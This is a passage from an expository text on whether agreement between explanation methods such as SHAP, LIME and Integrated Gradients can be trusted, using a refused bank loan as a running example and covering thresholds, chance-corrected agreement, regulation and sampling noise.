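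The theorem generalises this example. Choose any two ways in which a model's output might respond to small changes in one feature, such as rising or falling. A user sees the attributions and applies any rule to decide which of the two is true. Call the rule's specificity its probability of recognising the first behaviour, in the worst case over all models that have it, and its sensitivity the same for the second. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that for every complete and linear method

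$$\text{specificity}\leq 1-\text{sensitivity}$$

A coin toss already achieves equality. The proof builds two models that behave differently near the applicant, then changes the functions further away so that both models receive the same attribution. This requires reference inputs outside that nearby region and a class of models flexible enough to include the altered functions, such as neural networks of moderate size.

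The same two models work for every complete and linear method, so in the worst case, someone who sees five such methods agree is in no better position than someone who has run one.

SHAP and Integrated Gradients satisfy both axioms, and the theorem limits what anyone can infer from their output. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* makes a different claim when it describes the theorem as showing that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements, and that disagreement is therefore unavoidable. The theorem also does not force SHAP and Integrated Gradients to agree on every model, since they can differ when features interact.

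A worst-case result may matter little in practice if the worst cases are rare, so Bilodeau and colleagues also looked at average performance. For one family of simple curves with a randomly drawn coefficient, the sign of the attribution differed from the sign of the slope in 25% to 50% of cases. With only one feature, all complete and linear methods return the same number, so they all make the same errors. This matches the bottom row of the table above, where agreement leaves the probability unchanged.

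They then trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets, five tabular and three image. For 20 examples per dataset, they moved a feature up or down by up to a tenth of its range and recorded how the output changed. They used the attributions to predict whether raising the feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but every method was close to chance on images.

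SHAP measures a feature's contribution relative to a reference, so the number may be correct even when it doesn't predict the effect of a small change. It is a mistake to read the number as advice, but a refused applicant who hears that debt raised the estimated risk will naturally conclude that repaying some of it would help.

The bank can answer that question directly by running the model again with a lower debt figure. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 runs are enough to test whether a model is sensitive to ten features, detecting over 90% of real sensitivities with no false alarms, provided there is a known limit on how steeply the model's output can change.

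Günther and colleagues raise similar doubts about other kinds of explanation. They call an explanation informative only if it narrows the possible models to a less complex set, where complexity is measured by how well models in the set could fit random noise. By this standard, gradients and counterfactual explanations are uninformative if the model could be any differentiable function, and SHAP is uninformative if it could be any decision tree. The definition is demanding, because a counterfactual can truthfully tell an applicant that 4,000 euros less debt would have been enough, even if it reveals little about the rest of the model. Explanations become informative in their sense when the developer guarantees that the model is simple or smooth enough, or that the explanation holds throughout a neighbourhood of the case, but agreement between methods doesn't guarantee either of these.

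### Claims about the model and claims about the world

When several methods explain the same model, their agreement can support at most a claim about the model, such as "The model refused this applicant mainly because of debt", and not a claim about the world, such as "This applicant is likely to default because of debt". Researchers can compare models that make the same predictions to see how far an explanation depends on the choice of model.

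Thackshanaramana (2026), in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, did this with 24 tabular datasets. On each dataset, Thackshanaramana trained four models built from decision trees and one logistic regression, and repeated the training with three random seeds. The analysis used only the test cases that all five models had labelled the same way, which were 68.3% on average. Comparing the SHAP attributions of every pair of models on these cases gave 93,510 comparisons:

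| Models compared | Mean rank correlation | Pairs that differ in at least one of the top three features |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 0.57 | 76.8% |
| A tree model and logistic regression | 0.42 | 87.6% |
| Two tree models | 0.68 | about 70% (calculated from the other two rows) |

The top-three figures cover 20 of the datasets. Only 8.0% of pairs had no top-three feature in common, and a pair counts as different even if only the third feature differs. These models had the same top three in about 23% of comparisons, whereas two random rankings of ten features would have the same top three one time in 120.

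Thackshanaramana attributes the disagreement mainly to the type of model. In a logistic regression, the SHAP value of a feature is its weight multiplied by its distance from the average, regardless of the other features. A tree model can make debt matter only for applicants with low incomes, so its attribution for debt can also depend on income. This difference probably explains part of the gap, but it cannot explain all of it, because about 70% of pairs of tree models also differed in their top three features.

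The study is a preprint by a single author and has several other limits:

- The models gave each case the same label, but not necessarily the same probability. One may have estimated the risk at 0.55 and another at 0.95, and those outputs need different explanations.
- Thackshanaramana used an exact version of SHAP for the tree models and a sampled one for logistic regression. With LIME, on five datasets, the gap in mean correlation between the two kinds of pair shrank from 0.26 to 0.08.
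- A control experiment compared tree models trained with different random seeds and found a correlation of exactly 1.000. The seed makes no difference to training under that software's default settings, so the control probably compared identical models.
- Neural networks fit the account poorly. Among pairs of neural networks, 34.4% had a rank correlation below 0.5, not far from the 40% to 49% for pairs of different types.

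Other evidence suggests that neural networks vary a good deal. In *Signal or noise?*, researchers trained accurate networks to classify electrocardiograms, changing only the random seed. The correlation between the networks' attribution maps averaged just 0.52.

Models can rely on similar information even when their top features differ. In a dataset of adults' incomes, Thackshanaramana found that one tree model relied mainly on marital status, relationship and occupation, while logistic regression relied on education, sex and age. A fairness auditor would see sex in only one of the two explanations. But the relationship column records whether someone is a husband or a wife, so the tree model may have been using much of the same information.

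This is a reason not to treat either explanation as showing why people earn what they earn, especially since an analyst could pick the model that gives the reason they prefer. Each explanation may still accurately describe its own model.

Thackshanaramana suggests averaging the correlations between the models' explanations of each case. When the average for four models was above 0.7, a fifth model's explanation agreed with theirs 89.2% of the time, compared with 34.1% when the average was below 0.5. These cut-offs come from the same data as the results. They also predict only whether another model will agree, so meeting them doesn't show that an explanation is correct.

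Even complete agreement across methods and models would not establish a claim about the world. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026) show this with a small example in *Explainable AI needs formalization*. Suppose a model has to predict *Y* from two features, *X*₁ and *X*₂, where *X*₂ is unrelated to *Y* and *X*₁ = *Y* − *X*₂. The best model adds the two features, because adding *X*₂ removes the noise in *X*₁ and leaves exactly *Y*. If *Y* is 1 and *X*₂ is 3, then *X*₁ is −2. With averages of zero as the reference, SHAP and Integrated Gradients both assign −2 to *X*₁ and +3 to *X*₂, so the larger attribution goes to the feature that is unrelated to *Y*.

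Statisticians call *X*₂ a suppressor variable. Haufe and colleagues report that gradients, LIME and counterfactual explanations also give importance to such variables. The methods correctly show that the model's formula contains *X*₂. Any model that predicts *Y* perfectly from these two features would have to use *X*₂, so comparing models would not reveal the problem. In Haufe and colleagues' medical example, a disease is related to blood pressure but not to age. Blood pressure normally varies with age, so an accurate model may use age to adjust for this. A doctor who saw age near the top of every explanation could easily conclude that age is a risk factor for the disease.

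## Where should the acceptance threshold come from?

Suppose the bank runs both LIME and SHAP on every refusal and sends a letter only if their feature agreement over the top three features is high enough. It then has to choose a threshold. The 0.8 in the earlier loan example was arbitrary, and the practitioners that researchers have interviewed had no written thresholds for the bank to copy.

### Laws, supervisors and standards

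No law, financial supervisor or standards body appears to have set a minimum consistency score for explanations. Existing rules instead describe what the affected person must be able to learn.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to a clear and meaningful explanation of the role a high-risk AI system played in a decision that significantly affects them. The Act lists credit scoring as a high-risk use. Article 86 was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law entered into force a few days earlier. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026), the amendment moves the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for the rest. Article 86 is in a different chapter from those duties, so its own date may not have moved. But it covers only systems that the Act classes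 as high-risk, so it is uncertain whether a refused applicant can rely on it before December 2027.

The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on a similar right, under the EU's data protection regulation, in case C-203/22 (February 2025). A mobile phone operator in Austria had refused a customer a contract costing 10 euros a month after an automated credit check. The court held that the customer could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their data, and that a complex formula would not be enough. It added that the company might meet this requirement by saying how far different data would have changed the result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation. The words "actually applied" in effect require the explanation to be faithful, but the court did not say how to measure faithfulness.

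In the United States, Regulation B requires lenders to state the specific principal reasons for refusing credit. Its official commentary says that disclosing more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant. That number could guide the choice of *k*, but it does not determine how stable the reasons must be. The European Banking Authority's 2023 report on machine learning in banks' capital models discusses tools such as Shapley values without setting a minimum score for them. ISO/IEC TS 6254, a 2025 technical specification on explainability, describes aims and methods but also leaves the user to set the threshold.

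### Software and reliability scores

Explanation software usually gives the bank a score but no threshold for accepting it. Shapash's *Building confidence on explainability methods*, a tutorial for an open-source Python library, uses data on Titanic passengers to show how to calculate the average distance between explanations from several methods. To show what a distance such as 0.73 means, the software displays real passengers whose explanations differ by similar amounts. These examples are more informative than the number alone, but the user still has to decide by intuition whether the difference is acceptable.

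Researchers have also proposed scores that combine several kinds of consistency. Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, introduced the Explanation Reliability Index, which converts the average change in an explanation, Δ, into a score between 0 and 1:

$$\text{ERI}=\frac{1}{1+\Delta}$$

The score has separate versions for small changes to the input, duplicated features, retrained models, shifts in the data and successive moments in time. Scores near 1 are described as stable and scores near 0 as noise-like, but no cut-off between them is proposed.

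Their results suggest that a single cut-off would not work. Integrated Gradients scored 0.99 for stability under small input changes on a set of photographs, but its Δ on recordings of brain activity corresponds to a score of only 0.50. Sengupta and colleagues warn that changes in explanations of images are not directly comparable with changes in explanations of other kinds of data. On Norwegian electricity data, the temporal score works out at 0.53 for SHAP and 0.99 for a baseline of random attributions, so any cut-off between these would accept the random attributions and reject SHAP. The table behind these figures contains a negative Δ, which the definition rules out, so the exact values need checking.

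A constant explanation gets the maximum score of 1. In one comparison, a simple model using the features that Gradient × Input ranked highest explained 87% of the variation in its target, although Gradient × Input had a temporal score of only 0.21. A constant explanation was useless for this purpose but had a temporal score of 1. Sengupta and colleagues conclude that users should combine the index with a test of usefulness.

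Thackshanaramana does state thresholds for the score described in the previous section, which averages the correlations between different models' explanations of one case. An explanation that scores above 0.7 can be released with confidence, one between 0.5 and 0.7 should carry a warning, and anything lower should go to a human reviewer. In a worked example, the explanation for one defendant scores 0.38, so it would go to a reviewer.

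The 0.7 cut-off marks roughly the top quarter of scores in the study, and the 0.5 cut-off matches the study's definition of substantial disagreement. Thackshanaramana calls the score a heuristic without formal guarantees and advises care in applying the cut-offs elsewhere. A top-quarter cut-off ranks explanations against one another, so it would still have accepted a quarter of them if every explanation in the study had been twice as good.

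### Agreement by chance

A threshold should at least exclude agreement that two random rankings could easily reach. Suppose method B ranks the *d* features at random. Each feature in method A's top *k* then has a *k*/*d* chance of also being in B's top *k*, so the expected feature agreement is *k*/*d*. For the top three of the loan model's seven features, this is 3/7, or 0.43.

The average does not show how often chance produces a high score. There are 35 ways to choose three features out of seven, and counting how many of them share a given number of features with A's top three gives the full distribution:

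| Features shared | Feature agreement | Probability by chance | Chance-corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 11% | −0.75 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 51% | −0.17 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 34% | 0.42 |
| 3 | 1 | 3% | 1 |

The two methods had a feature agreement of 0.67 on the refused loan. Random rankings would score at least that high 37% of the time, so this score alone is very weak evidence that the methods describe the same model.

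The last column comes from a standard correction. *Comparing Two Partitions of Non-Equal Sets of Units* (2018), a study of how to compare groupings of data, gives its general form:

$$\text{corrected score}=\frac{\text{score}-\text{expected score}}{\text{maximum score}-\text{expected score}}$$

For the loan, the corrected score is (0.67 − 0.43)/(1 − 0.43) = 0.42. A score of 0 means the agreement is what chance would produce on average, and 1 means it is perfect.

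The correction matters more as *k* approaches the number of features. A list of the top five of seven features leaves out only two, so any two lists share at least three features and feature agreement cannot fall below 0.6. Pairs of random rankings average 0.71, and a bank that compared the top five and required 0.8 would accept 52% of them. Correction reduces a feature agreement of 0.8 at *k* = 5 to 0.30, which is lower than the 0.42 for the loan at *k* = 3.

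Spearman's correlation already averages zero for random rankings. For the loan it was 0.93, and only 17 of the 5,040 possible orders of seven features, or about 0.3%, would score at least as high. The same two explanations therefore agree well beyond chance on this measure but not on the other. LIME and SHAP clearly do not rank the features independently of each other, but we can infer little from this about the three reasons in the letter.

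*Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) shows a similar split with real data. The researchers ran Kernel SHAP repeatedly and counted how often two runs on the same case differed by more than a randomised baseline. On the Give Me Some Credit dataset, almost no pairs of runs exceeded the baseline when the researchers measured the distance between attribution values. When they measured the overlap of the top three features, between 10% and 65% of comparisons exceeded it, depending on the model and the choice of background data. A threshold based on distance would have accepted nearly all these explanations, including many whose top features changed from run to run.

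Beating chance is a low bar in any case, since two copies of the constant procedure would do so by the widest possible margin.

### Scales from other fields

Once a score is corrected for chance, the bank can compare it with scales that other fields use. The best known are for Cohen's kappa, which measures how well two people agree when they sort the same items into categories. *Generalization of Clustering Agreements and Distances for Overlapping Clusters and Network Communities* (2014) describes kappa as one of the most widely used measures of its kind.

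For top-*k* lists, kappa and corrected feature agreement are equal. Kappa treats the two explanation methods as raters that sort each of the seven features into "top three" or "not top three". In the loan example, both methods include debt and credit history and leave out employment, age and postcode, so they agree on 5/7 of the features, or 0.71. The agreement expected by chance is (3/7)² + (4/7)² = 0.51, so the corrected score is (0.71 − 0.51)/(1 − 0.51) = 0.42, as before. Researchers who study feature selection, the choice of which variables a model should use, call this quantity the Kuncheva index.

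Three scales rate the same score differently. Landis and Koch published one for kappa in *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data* (1977). Klaus Krippendorff's textbook *Content Analysis* proposes cut-offs for his alpha, a related measure for researchers who code texts. Nogueira, Sechidis and Brown adapted a third scale to feature selection in *On the Stability of Feature Selection Algorithms* (2018).

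| Scale | Cut-offs | Verdict on 0.42 |
|---|---|---|
| Landis and Koch | 0.41–0.60 moderate, 0.61–0.80 substantial | Moderate |
| Krippendorff | 0.667 for tentative conclusions, 0.800 for firm ones | Too low |
| Nogueira and colleagues | Below 0.40 poor, above 0.75 excellent | Intermediate |

These cut-offs are conventions, and Landis and Koch called their own divisions arbitrary. Krippendorff advised researchers to choose a standard based on how harmful a wrong conclusion would be, which a fixed scale cannot reflect.

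Short lists also make many thresholds equivalent. When each list contains three of seven features, the corrected score can only be −0.75, −0.17, 0.42 or 1. Cut-offs of 0.61, 0.667, 0.75 and 0.80 therefore all accept an explanation only if all three features match. A bank would accept the same explanations whether it required "substantial" or "excellent" agreement.

Longer lists allow finer distinctions, but the scores are hard to interpret. *An information theoretic approach to quantify the stability of feature selection* (2024) describes a simulation in which some of a procedure's 100 runs return one fixed ranking and the rest return random ones. If 50 runs return the fixed ranking, only a quarter of all pairs of runs match and the expected Kuncheva index is about 0.25, so a procedure that gives the same answer half the time would count as poor. About 87 runs must return the fixed ranking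 for the index to reach 0.75. The index also ignores order within the list, so two runs that pick the same 600 features out of 2,000 score 1 even if they rank them completely differently.

The main reason to doubt that these scales transfer from human raters to explanation methods is that the raters follow the same instructions. If two raters put an item in different categories, at least one has probably made a mistake or the instructions were unclear. LIME and SHAP can disagree and both be right, because they define importance differently. The scales fit rerun stability better, because repeated runs of one method perform the same task.

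### Comparison with a reference

The bank could compare its score with one it already understands, such as the method's own variation between runs, instead of using a general scale. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) examines whether explanations change when numerical features such as age enter the model as ranges. The researchers first ran SHAP and LIME repeatedly on the unchanged data and compared every pair of runs. They called a change "large" if it exceeded 95% of the differences between those runs.

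This rule separates a real change from random variation, but it makes a poor acceptance threshold. A noisy method varies a lot between runs, so it gets a lenient limit, while an exact version of SHAP has no variation and fails at the slightest change. The user can also loosen the limit by using fewer samples. Sampling error shrinks with the square root of the number of samples, so cutting LIME's imaginary applicants from 5,000 to 500 would roughly triple the variation that counts as normal.

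The threshold could also be based on how explanation methods usually perform on similar data. In *Explainable AI for Credit Risk Assessment*, Alkhyeli (2023) measured the stability of SHAP and LIME and their agreement with each other on five credit datasets, to provide benchmarks for model builders. A bank could use such benchmarks to notice that its own explanations are unusually unstable, but they would not show that the usual stability is good enough for a refusal letter.

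Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, ran the most explicit pass-or-fail tests. They trained neural networks to detect a collapsed lung (pneumothorax) or pneumonia in chest X-rays and explained the networks' outputs with eight kinds of saliency map. To test cross-model agreement, they compared the maps for two separately trained networks, with either the same design or different designs. They measured agreement by structural similarity, which is 1 for identical images and 0 for images with no structure in common.

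Each comparison had two acceptance thresholds. The low one was 0.5, the midpoint of the scale. The high one was the similarity between two networks that Arun and colleagues had trained to locate the disease, which was 0.976 for pneumothorax and 0.802 for pneumonia.

They also replaced the model's learned weights with random ones to test whether the maps depended on the model. A method passed if its new map was less similar to the original than maps of two different patients normally are to each other. In a fourth test, they checked how well each map located the disease, compared with an average of all the regions doctors had marked.

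| Test | Methods passing for pneumothorax (of 8) | Methods passing for pneumonia (of 8) |
|---|---|---|
| Locates disease better than the average region | 1 | 1 |
| Changes enough when weights are random | 3 | 6 |
| Two networks of the same design, low mark | 2 | 4 |
| Two networks of the same design, high mark | 0 | 1 |
| Two networks of different designs, low mark | 0 | 3 |
| Two networks of different designs, high mark | 0 | 0 |

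The number of acceptable methods depends heavily on the reference. For two pneumonia networks of the same design, half the methods pass the low threshold, but only one, XRAI, passes the high threshold. XRAI's score of 0.836 would have failed the threshold for pneumothorax.

Neither mark has a strong justification. The low mark is the midpoint of the similarity scale, which has no special meaning. Arun and colleagues had already calculated the average similarity between maps of different patients, which would have been a better minimum. The high mark comes from networks trained on outlines that doctors had drawn, whereas a saliency map describes a classifier that can use anything in the image. Most of an X-ray also lies outside the diseased region, so two networks' outputs will be very similar if both leave that area blank. The pneumothorax networks had a similarity of 0.976 but only moderate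 accuracy in locating the disease (0.404 on a measure where 1 is perfect).

XRAI had the highest cross-model agreement on both datasets and was the only method to locate disease better than the average region. It also failed the random-weights test on both, because its maps changed too little when the model's learned weights were randomized. A hospital that chose a method by its consistency score would have chosen XRAI. A test of whether the explanation depends on the model should therefore come before any threshold for consistency.

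### What people tolerate

If explanations are for people, the threshold could be the point at which people start to object. One of the studies in *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* set out to find it. The researchers interviewed 15 education experts, each of whom imagined teaching a course with more than 100 students. Two models of the same design, both 96.65% accurate, gave predictions about three students and reasons for them. The conflict grew from one student to the next:

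- For the first student, the models agreed on the prediction and gave slightly different reasons.
- For the second, they agreed on the prediction and gave completely different reasons.
- For the third, they disagreed on the prediction as well.

The experts also saw the same kinds of conflict between two human teaching assistants. Their trust in the models fell considerably with the second student, while their trust in the assistants stayed about the same. Three of the 15 could not imagine two models of the same design agreeing on a prediction for different reasons, but all of them found this believable for assistants.

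The experts therefore seem to stop tolerating disagreement between models somewhere between slightly different and completely different reasons. This range is too wide to give a number, since it could mean requiring the models to share one of their top three features or all three. The second student's case also differed from the first in that one model's reasons were easier to act on, so some experts may have trusted only that model because its advice was more useful. To find a threshold, researchers would have to show people many pairs of explanations with known scores and record where they begin to object, which no study appears to have done.

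Even a precise answer might apply only to the people who gave it. In *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026), participants gave 2,004 ratings of counterfactual explanations, about 24 for each explanation. Raters agreed little with one another, and even their averaged ratings were only modestly reliable. Each person's ratings of different qualities were closely correlated, so the raters probably disagreed because their opinions differed, not because they answered carelessly. Dembinsky and colleagues also cite research in which ratings of the same explanation varied with the task and the participant's cultural background.

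The education experts accepted inconsistencies from human assistants that they did not accept from models, although the researchers told them that both had the same information. Their tolerance reflected what they expected of people and machines, and had little to do with how likely either was to be wrong. The bank could use a threshold from such a study to predict when applicants will complain, but not to detect when its explanations are misleading them.

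### The cost of mistakes

The bank can also start from the consequences of its decision. Let *p* be the probability that an explanation is wrong. Sending it has an expected cost of *p* times the cost of a wrong explanation, and withholding it has a fixed cost, such as an employee's time to review the case by hand. The bank should therefore send the explanation if

$$p<\frac{\text{cost of withholding}}{\text{cost of a wrong explanation}}$$

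Suppose a manual review costs 50 euros and a wrong reason in a letter costs 250 euros on average in complaints and corrections. The bank should then send an explanation only if the probability of error is below 0.20. For an analyst looking for faults in the model, a wrong explanation may waste an hour of work, and a much higher probability of error would be acceptable. Of the five approaches, only this one explains why the threshold should be stricter for some uses than for others.

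To apply the rule, the bank needs a probability of error, but it has only a consistency score. In the earlier example, two methods were each right 70% of the time. When they agreed, they were wrong in 16% of cases if their errors were independent and in 25% if the errors had a correlation of 0.5. With a limit of 0.20, the bank should send the letter in the first situation and withhold it in the second, but it usually cannot tell which situation applies.

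*From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (2024) uses simulations to correlate the agreement between equally accurate models with how closely their explanations match the process that generated the data. The correlation was at most about 0.79 for SHAP and 0.70 for LIME. Agreement was therefore informative, but a correlation does not give the share of explanations that are wrong at a given score. The paper also tests explanations as claims about the world, whereas the bank needs to know whether an explanation is right about its model.

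Stradiotti, Teso and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing What You Cannot Explain*, offer a more practical approach. They train a second model to score the quality of each explanation, using examples labelled good or bad, and withhold both the prediction and the explanation if the score falls below a threshold. They suggest two ways to set the threshold. One is to choose a rejection rate that staff can handle. If the bank's employees can review 50 of every 1,000 refusals, the threshold is set so that 5% of explanations score below it. The other is to match the rejection rate to the share of labelled examples that were bad.

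Both rules fix how many explanations the bank rejects, but how well they work depends on how well the scores separate good explanations from bad ones. In tests on five datasets, the probability that a good explanation scored higher than a bad one ranged from 0.67 to 0.99, compared with 0.50 for guessing. At 0.67, any threshold lets many bad explanations through or rejects many good ones. The researchers also partly chose the share of bad explanations, because they labelled the 10% with the lowest faithfulness and the 10% with the lowest stability as bad on every dataset.

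For some claims, such as whether a lower debt would have reduced the estimated risk, the bank could measure the probability of error directly by running the model again. It could do this for several hundred past refusals, record how often the explanation was wrong at each level of agreement, and set the threshold where the error rate falls below 0.20. But a bank that can check a claim this way hardly needs a consistency threshold for it, except to save computing time. The threshold is most useful for claims that are hard to check, such as which feature mattered most, but the error rate is also hardest to measure for those claims.

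### Averages, single cases and uncertain scores

A threshold can apply to the average over many cases or to each case separately, and the two can lead to opposite decisions. In Thackshanaramana's comparisons of models, the average rank correlation was 0.57, which passes a threshold of 0.5, but 35.4% of the individual comparisons were below 0.5. The share of comparisons that fail also depends on the threshold chosen, with 18.0% below 0.3 and 57.7% below 0.7.

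The documentation for Shapash also warns that averages do not always represent individual cases. In its Titanic example, the port where a passenger boarded had opposite effects in the explanations of very similar passengers. Averages are suitable for choosing a method or comparing software. But a refused applicant gets one letter, so the bank needs a threshold that applies to each case. It could also set a limit on the share of cases that may fail, for example 5%, and treat exceeding it as a sign that something is wrong with the method in general.

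A score for a single case is based on less data, so it is more uncertain. Suppose the bank requires that at least 80% of LIME runs name the same main reason. It runs LIME 20 times on one refusal, and 17 runs name debt. The observed share is 85%, but the 95% confidence interval is 64% to 95%, so the true share could easily be below the threshold. With 170 of 200 runs naming debt, the interval narrows to 79% to 89%, which still extends just below 80%.

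A cautious bank would require the lower end of the interval to meet the threshold. It would then reject some stable explanations because it had run the method too few times, and it would need a rule for when to stop sampling. If it instead accepted any observed share of 80% or more, some explanations would pass by luck, especially if someone could repeat the test until it passed. The bank should therefore write down the number of runs, the threshold, the measure and *k* before it sees any explanations.

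## When is rerunning the same method enough?

If an explanation of the refused loan fails the bank's threshold, the easiest response is to run the same method again with more samples. This helps only if random sampling caused the failure. If two explanations differ because one compares the applicant with the average customer and the other with someone with no debt, extra samples won't remove the difference.

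### Four checks before changing the method

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* proposes a short protocol for finding out why two attributions disagree:

1. Check that both explain the same model output and use the same features.
2. Check that both treat absent features in the same way and use the same reference input.
3. Measure the approximation error of each against a much larger run.
4. Report a real disagreement only if the first three checks find no difference that could explain it.

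The model output matters because many models calculate a score called the log-odds and then convert it to a probability, and software can explain either. Suppose that, starting from a probability of 0.5, credit history adds 4 to the log-odds of default, savings subtract 2 and debt adds 1.9. Savings outrank debt on the log-odds scale, but on the probability scale SHAP gives debt 0.218 and savings −0.215, so debt ranks higher. The features have to match too. If one analyst enters postcode as a single feature and another splits it into twenty columns, each column may rank near the bottom even if postcode as a whole ranks first.

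Changing the reference input can even reverse the sign of an attribution. Suppose the model lowers the estimated risk by 0.01 for every 1,000 euros of income, and the applicant earns 30,000. Income has an attribution of +0.10 if the reference is the average applicant, who earns 40,000, and −0.05 if it is the average refused applicant, who earns 25,000. Both are correct, because each measures the effect of income relative to a different reference. Integrated Gradients gives an attribution of exactly zero to any feature that equals its reference value, so if the reference input has no debt, an applicant without debt would never see "no debt" as a reason for approval. Schlegel and Hänsch describe the same problem in images, where regions that match the reference can score low even when they are important.

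Methods also differ in how they fill in absent features. Suppose income and savings always rise and fall together in the bank's data, and the model uses only income. If SHAP fills in the two features independently, savings gets zero credit. If it fills in the missing feature based on the known one, the savings figure reveals the income, so the two features share the credit equally.

Settings have a similar effect in methods that hide parts of an input. Schlegel and Hänsch filled hidden patches of a radar image in five ways, two using a fixed value and three random, and repeated the sampling for the random ones. Repetition could reduce the noise in those three, but it could not make the results from the two fixed values agree. LIME's main setting is the width of the neighbourhood around the applicant. The default is three quarters of the square root of the number of features, or about 2 for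 the loan model, and changing it changes the neighbourhood being explained.

SHAP is exact on the loan model once the background values are fixed, so it does not need the third check. With twenty features, an exact calculation would need 1,048,576 subsets. But the software's default limit, according to Amparore and colleagues, is 2,048 plus twice the number of features, which is 2,088 subsets, or 0.2% of the total.

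Approximation error can be the same on every run. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* uses the function 1 − e^(−5x) to show how a derivative can mislead. Between *x* = 0 and *x* = 1, the output rises by 0.993, which is also the exact Integrated Gradients attribution. A program that splits the path into ten steps and takes the derivative at the end of each would return 0.766 every time, so its rerun stability would be perfect despite the error. The error shows up only in a run with more steps or in a check that the attributions sum to the change in output.

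Two methods can pass the first three checks and still disagree. For example, suppose a model multiplies one feature by the square of another, with both features equal to 1 and a reference input of zero. SHAP gives each feature 1/2, because neither has any effect without the other. Integrated Gradients gives the first 1/3 and the second 2/3, because the output is more sensitive to the squared feature along the path. More sampling will not remove this difference. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* states elsewhere that the methods must also use the same path before a disagreement counts as evidence about the model. By that stricter rule, this difference comes from the methods rather than the model.

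LIME and SHAP will usually fail the second check, so the protocol rarely classes their disagreements as real. That diagnosis is sensible, but the bank still has to give one reason in the letter.

### How sampling noise changes a ranking

Suppose a method's true attribution for debt is 0.02 higher than its true attribution for credit history. Each random sample gives an estimate of this difference with a standard deviation of 0.2. If the samples are independent, the average of *n* estimates has a standard error of 0.2/√*n*. With 100 samples, the standard error is 0.02, as large as the difference itself, and credit history wrongly ranks above debt in 16% of runs.

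For a true difference δ and a per-sample standard deviation σ, the number of samples needed is

$$n=\left(\frac{z\,\sigma}{\delta}\right)^2$$

where *z* depends on the error rate the bank will accept. For 2.5% it is 1.96, which gives 384.2, or 385 samples after rounding up.

| Samples | Standard error | Runs with the wrong order | Pairs of runs that disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.040 | 31% | 43% |
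| 100 | 0.020 | 16% | 27% |
| 385 | 0.010 | 2.5% | 5% |
| 1,000 | 0.006 | 0.08% | 0.2% |

Halving the standard error takes four times as many samples. Detecting a gap half as large also takes four times as many, so a true difference of 0.01 would need 1,537 samples for the same 2.5%. If the two attributions are exactly equal, no number of samples will determine their order, and they should be reported as tied.

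The calculation requires the standard deviation of the difference. The bank cannot get this from separate error bars for debt and history because both estimates use the same samples, so their errors may partly cancel or add up.

Instead of one run with 1,000 samples, the bank could average ten runs with 100 samples each. The precision is the same if the method is unbiased, meaning its errors average out to zero. The spread of the ten runs also shows how noisy the method is. But if small runs tend to err in one direction, averaging them preserves that error, while a single larger run reduces it. The bank has to average all ten runs, because keeping only the one it likes best would be cherry-picking.

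### Rules for when to stop

A stopping rule measures the noise while the method runs and ends the sampling once the noise is small enough. Covert and Lee (2020), in *Improving KernelSHAP*, proposed one for SHAP. The software computes several separate estimates from small batches of *m* samples while it accumulates a large run of *n*. The variance between the batches, multiplied by *m*/*n*, approximates the variance of the large run. Sampling stops when the largest standard deviation of any feature's value is a small enough fraction *t* of the gap between the highest and lowest values:

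$$\max_i \mathrm{sd}(\phi_i)<t\,\bigl(\max_i\phi_i-\min_i\phi_i\bigr)$$

Covert and Lee suggest *t* = 0.01. Suppose the highest value is 0.35 and the lowest is −0.05. The gap is then 0.40, so the largest standard deviation has to fall below 0.01 × 0.40 = 0.004. If it is 0.012 after 1,000 samples, it must shrink by a factor of three, which takes nine times as many samples. The software can therefore forecast that it will need about 9,000 samples in total.

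Meeting this rule doesn't guarantee a correct ranking. If two features differ by 0.005 and each has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.004, their order is wrong in 19% of runs. The rule limits the error relative to the whole range of values, so the error can still be large compared with the difference between two close features.

Covert and Lee also found that KernelSHAP needs fewer samples if, whenever it draws a random subset of features, it also evaluates the complementary subset. On four datasets, ordinary KernelSHAP needed between 2.5 and 14 times as many samples as this paired version to reach the same accuracy.

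Later software has changed the rule. *shapr* (2025), a package for R and Python, explains many predictions together and stops when the median prediction meets the criterion. Nearly half of a bank's applicants could then have explanations noisier than the limit. *SIM-Shapley* (2025) uses a looser setting of 0.025 for its own estimator. Raising the setting from 0.01 to 0.025 in KernelSHAP would cut the number of samples to about a sixth.

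*Statistical Stability Indices for LIME* (Visani, Bagli and colleagues, 2020) proposes two scores, each from 0 to 100. The user runs LIME repeatedly on one case, for example ten times, and compares every pair of runs. The first score is the average share of selected features that two runs have in common. The second measures how often the 95% confidence intervals for a feature's coefficient overlap between runs. The second score is a poor guide to sample size, because two correctly calculated 95% intervals for the same quantity overlap more than 99% of the time, however wide they are. A low score is therefore a clear warning, but a high one may only mean that the intervals are wide.

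*S-LIME* (Zhou, Hooker and Wang, 2021) builds a test into the method. This version of LIME adds features to the explanation one at a time, choosing the one most correlated with what the linear formula has not yet explained. Before each choice, it compares the two leading candidates and estimates the probability that a fresh sample would reverse their order. If this probability exceeds a chosen level, such as 0.05, the method draws more imaginary applicants, up to a maximum. With a measured gap of 0.02, a standard deviation of 0.2 and a level of 0.025, it would need about 769 samples. This is twice the 385 calculated earlier because the measured gap is itself uncertain.

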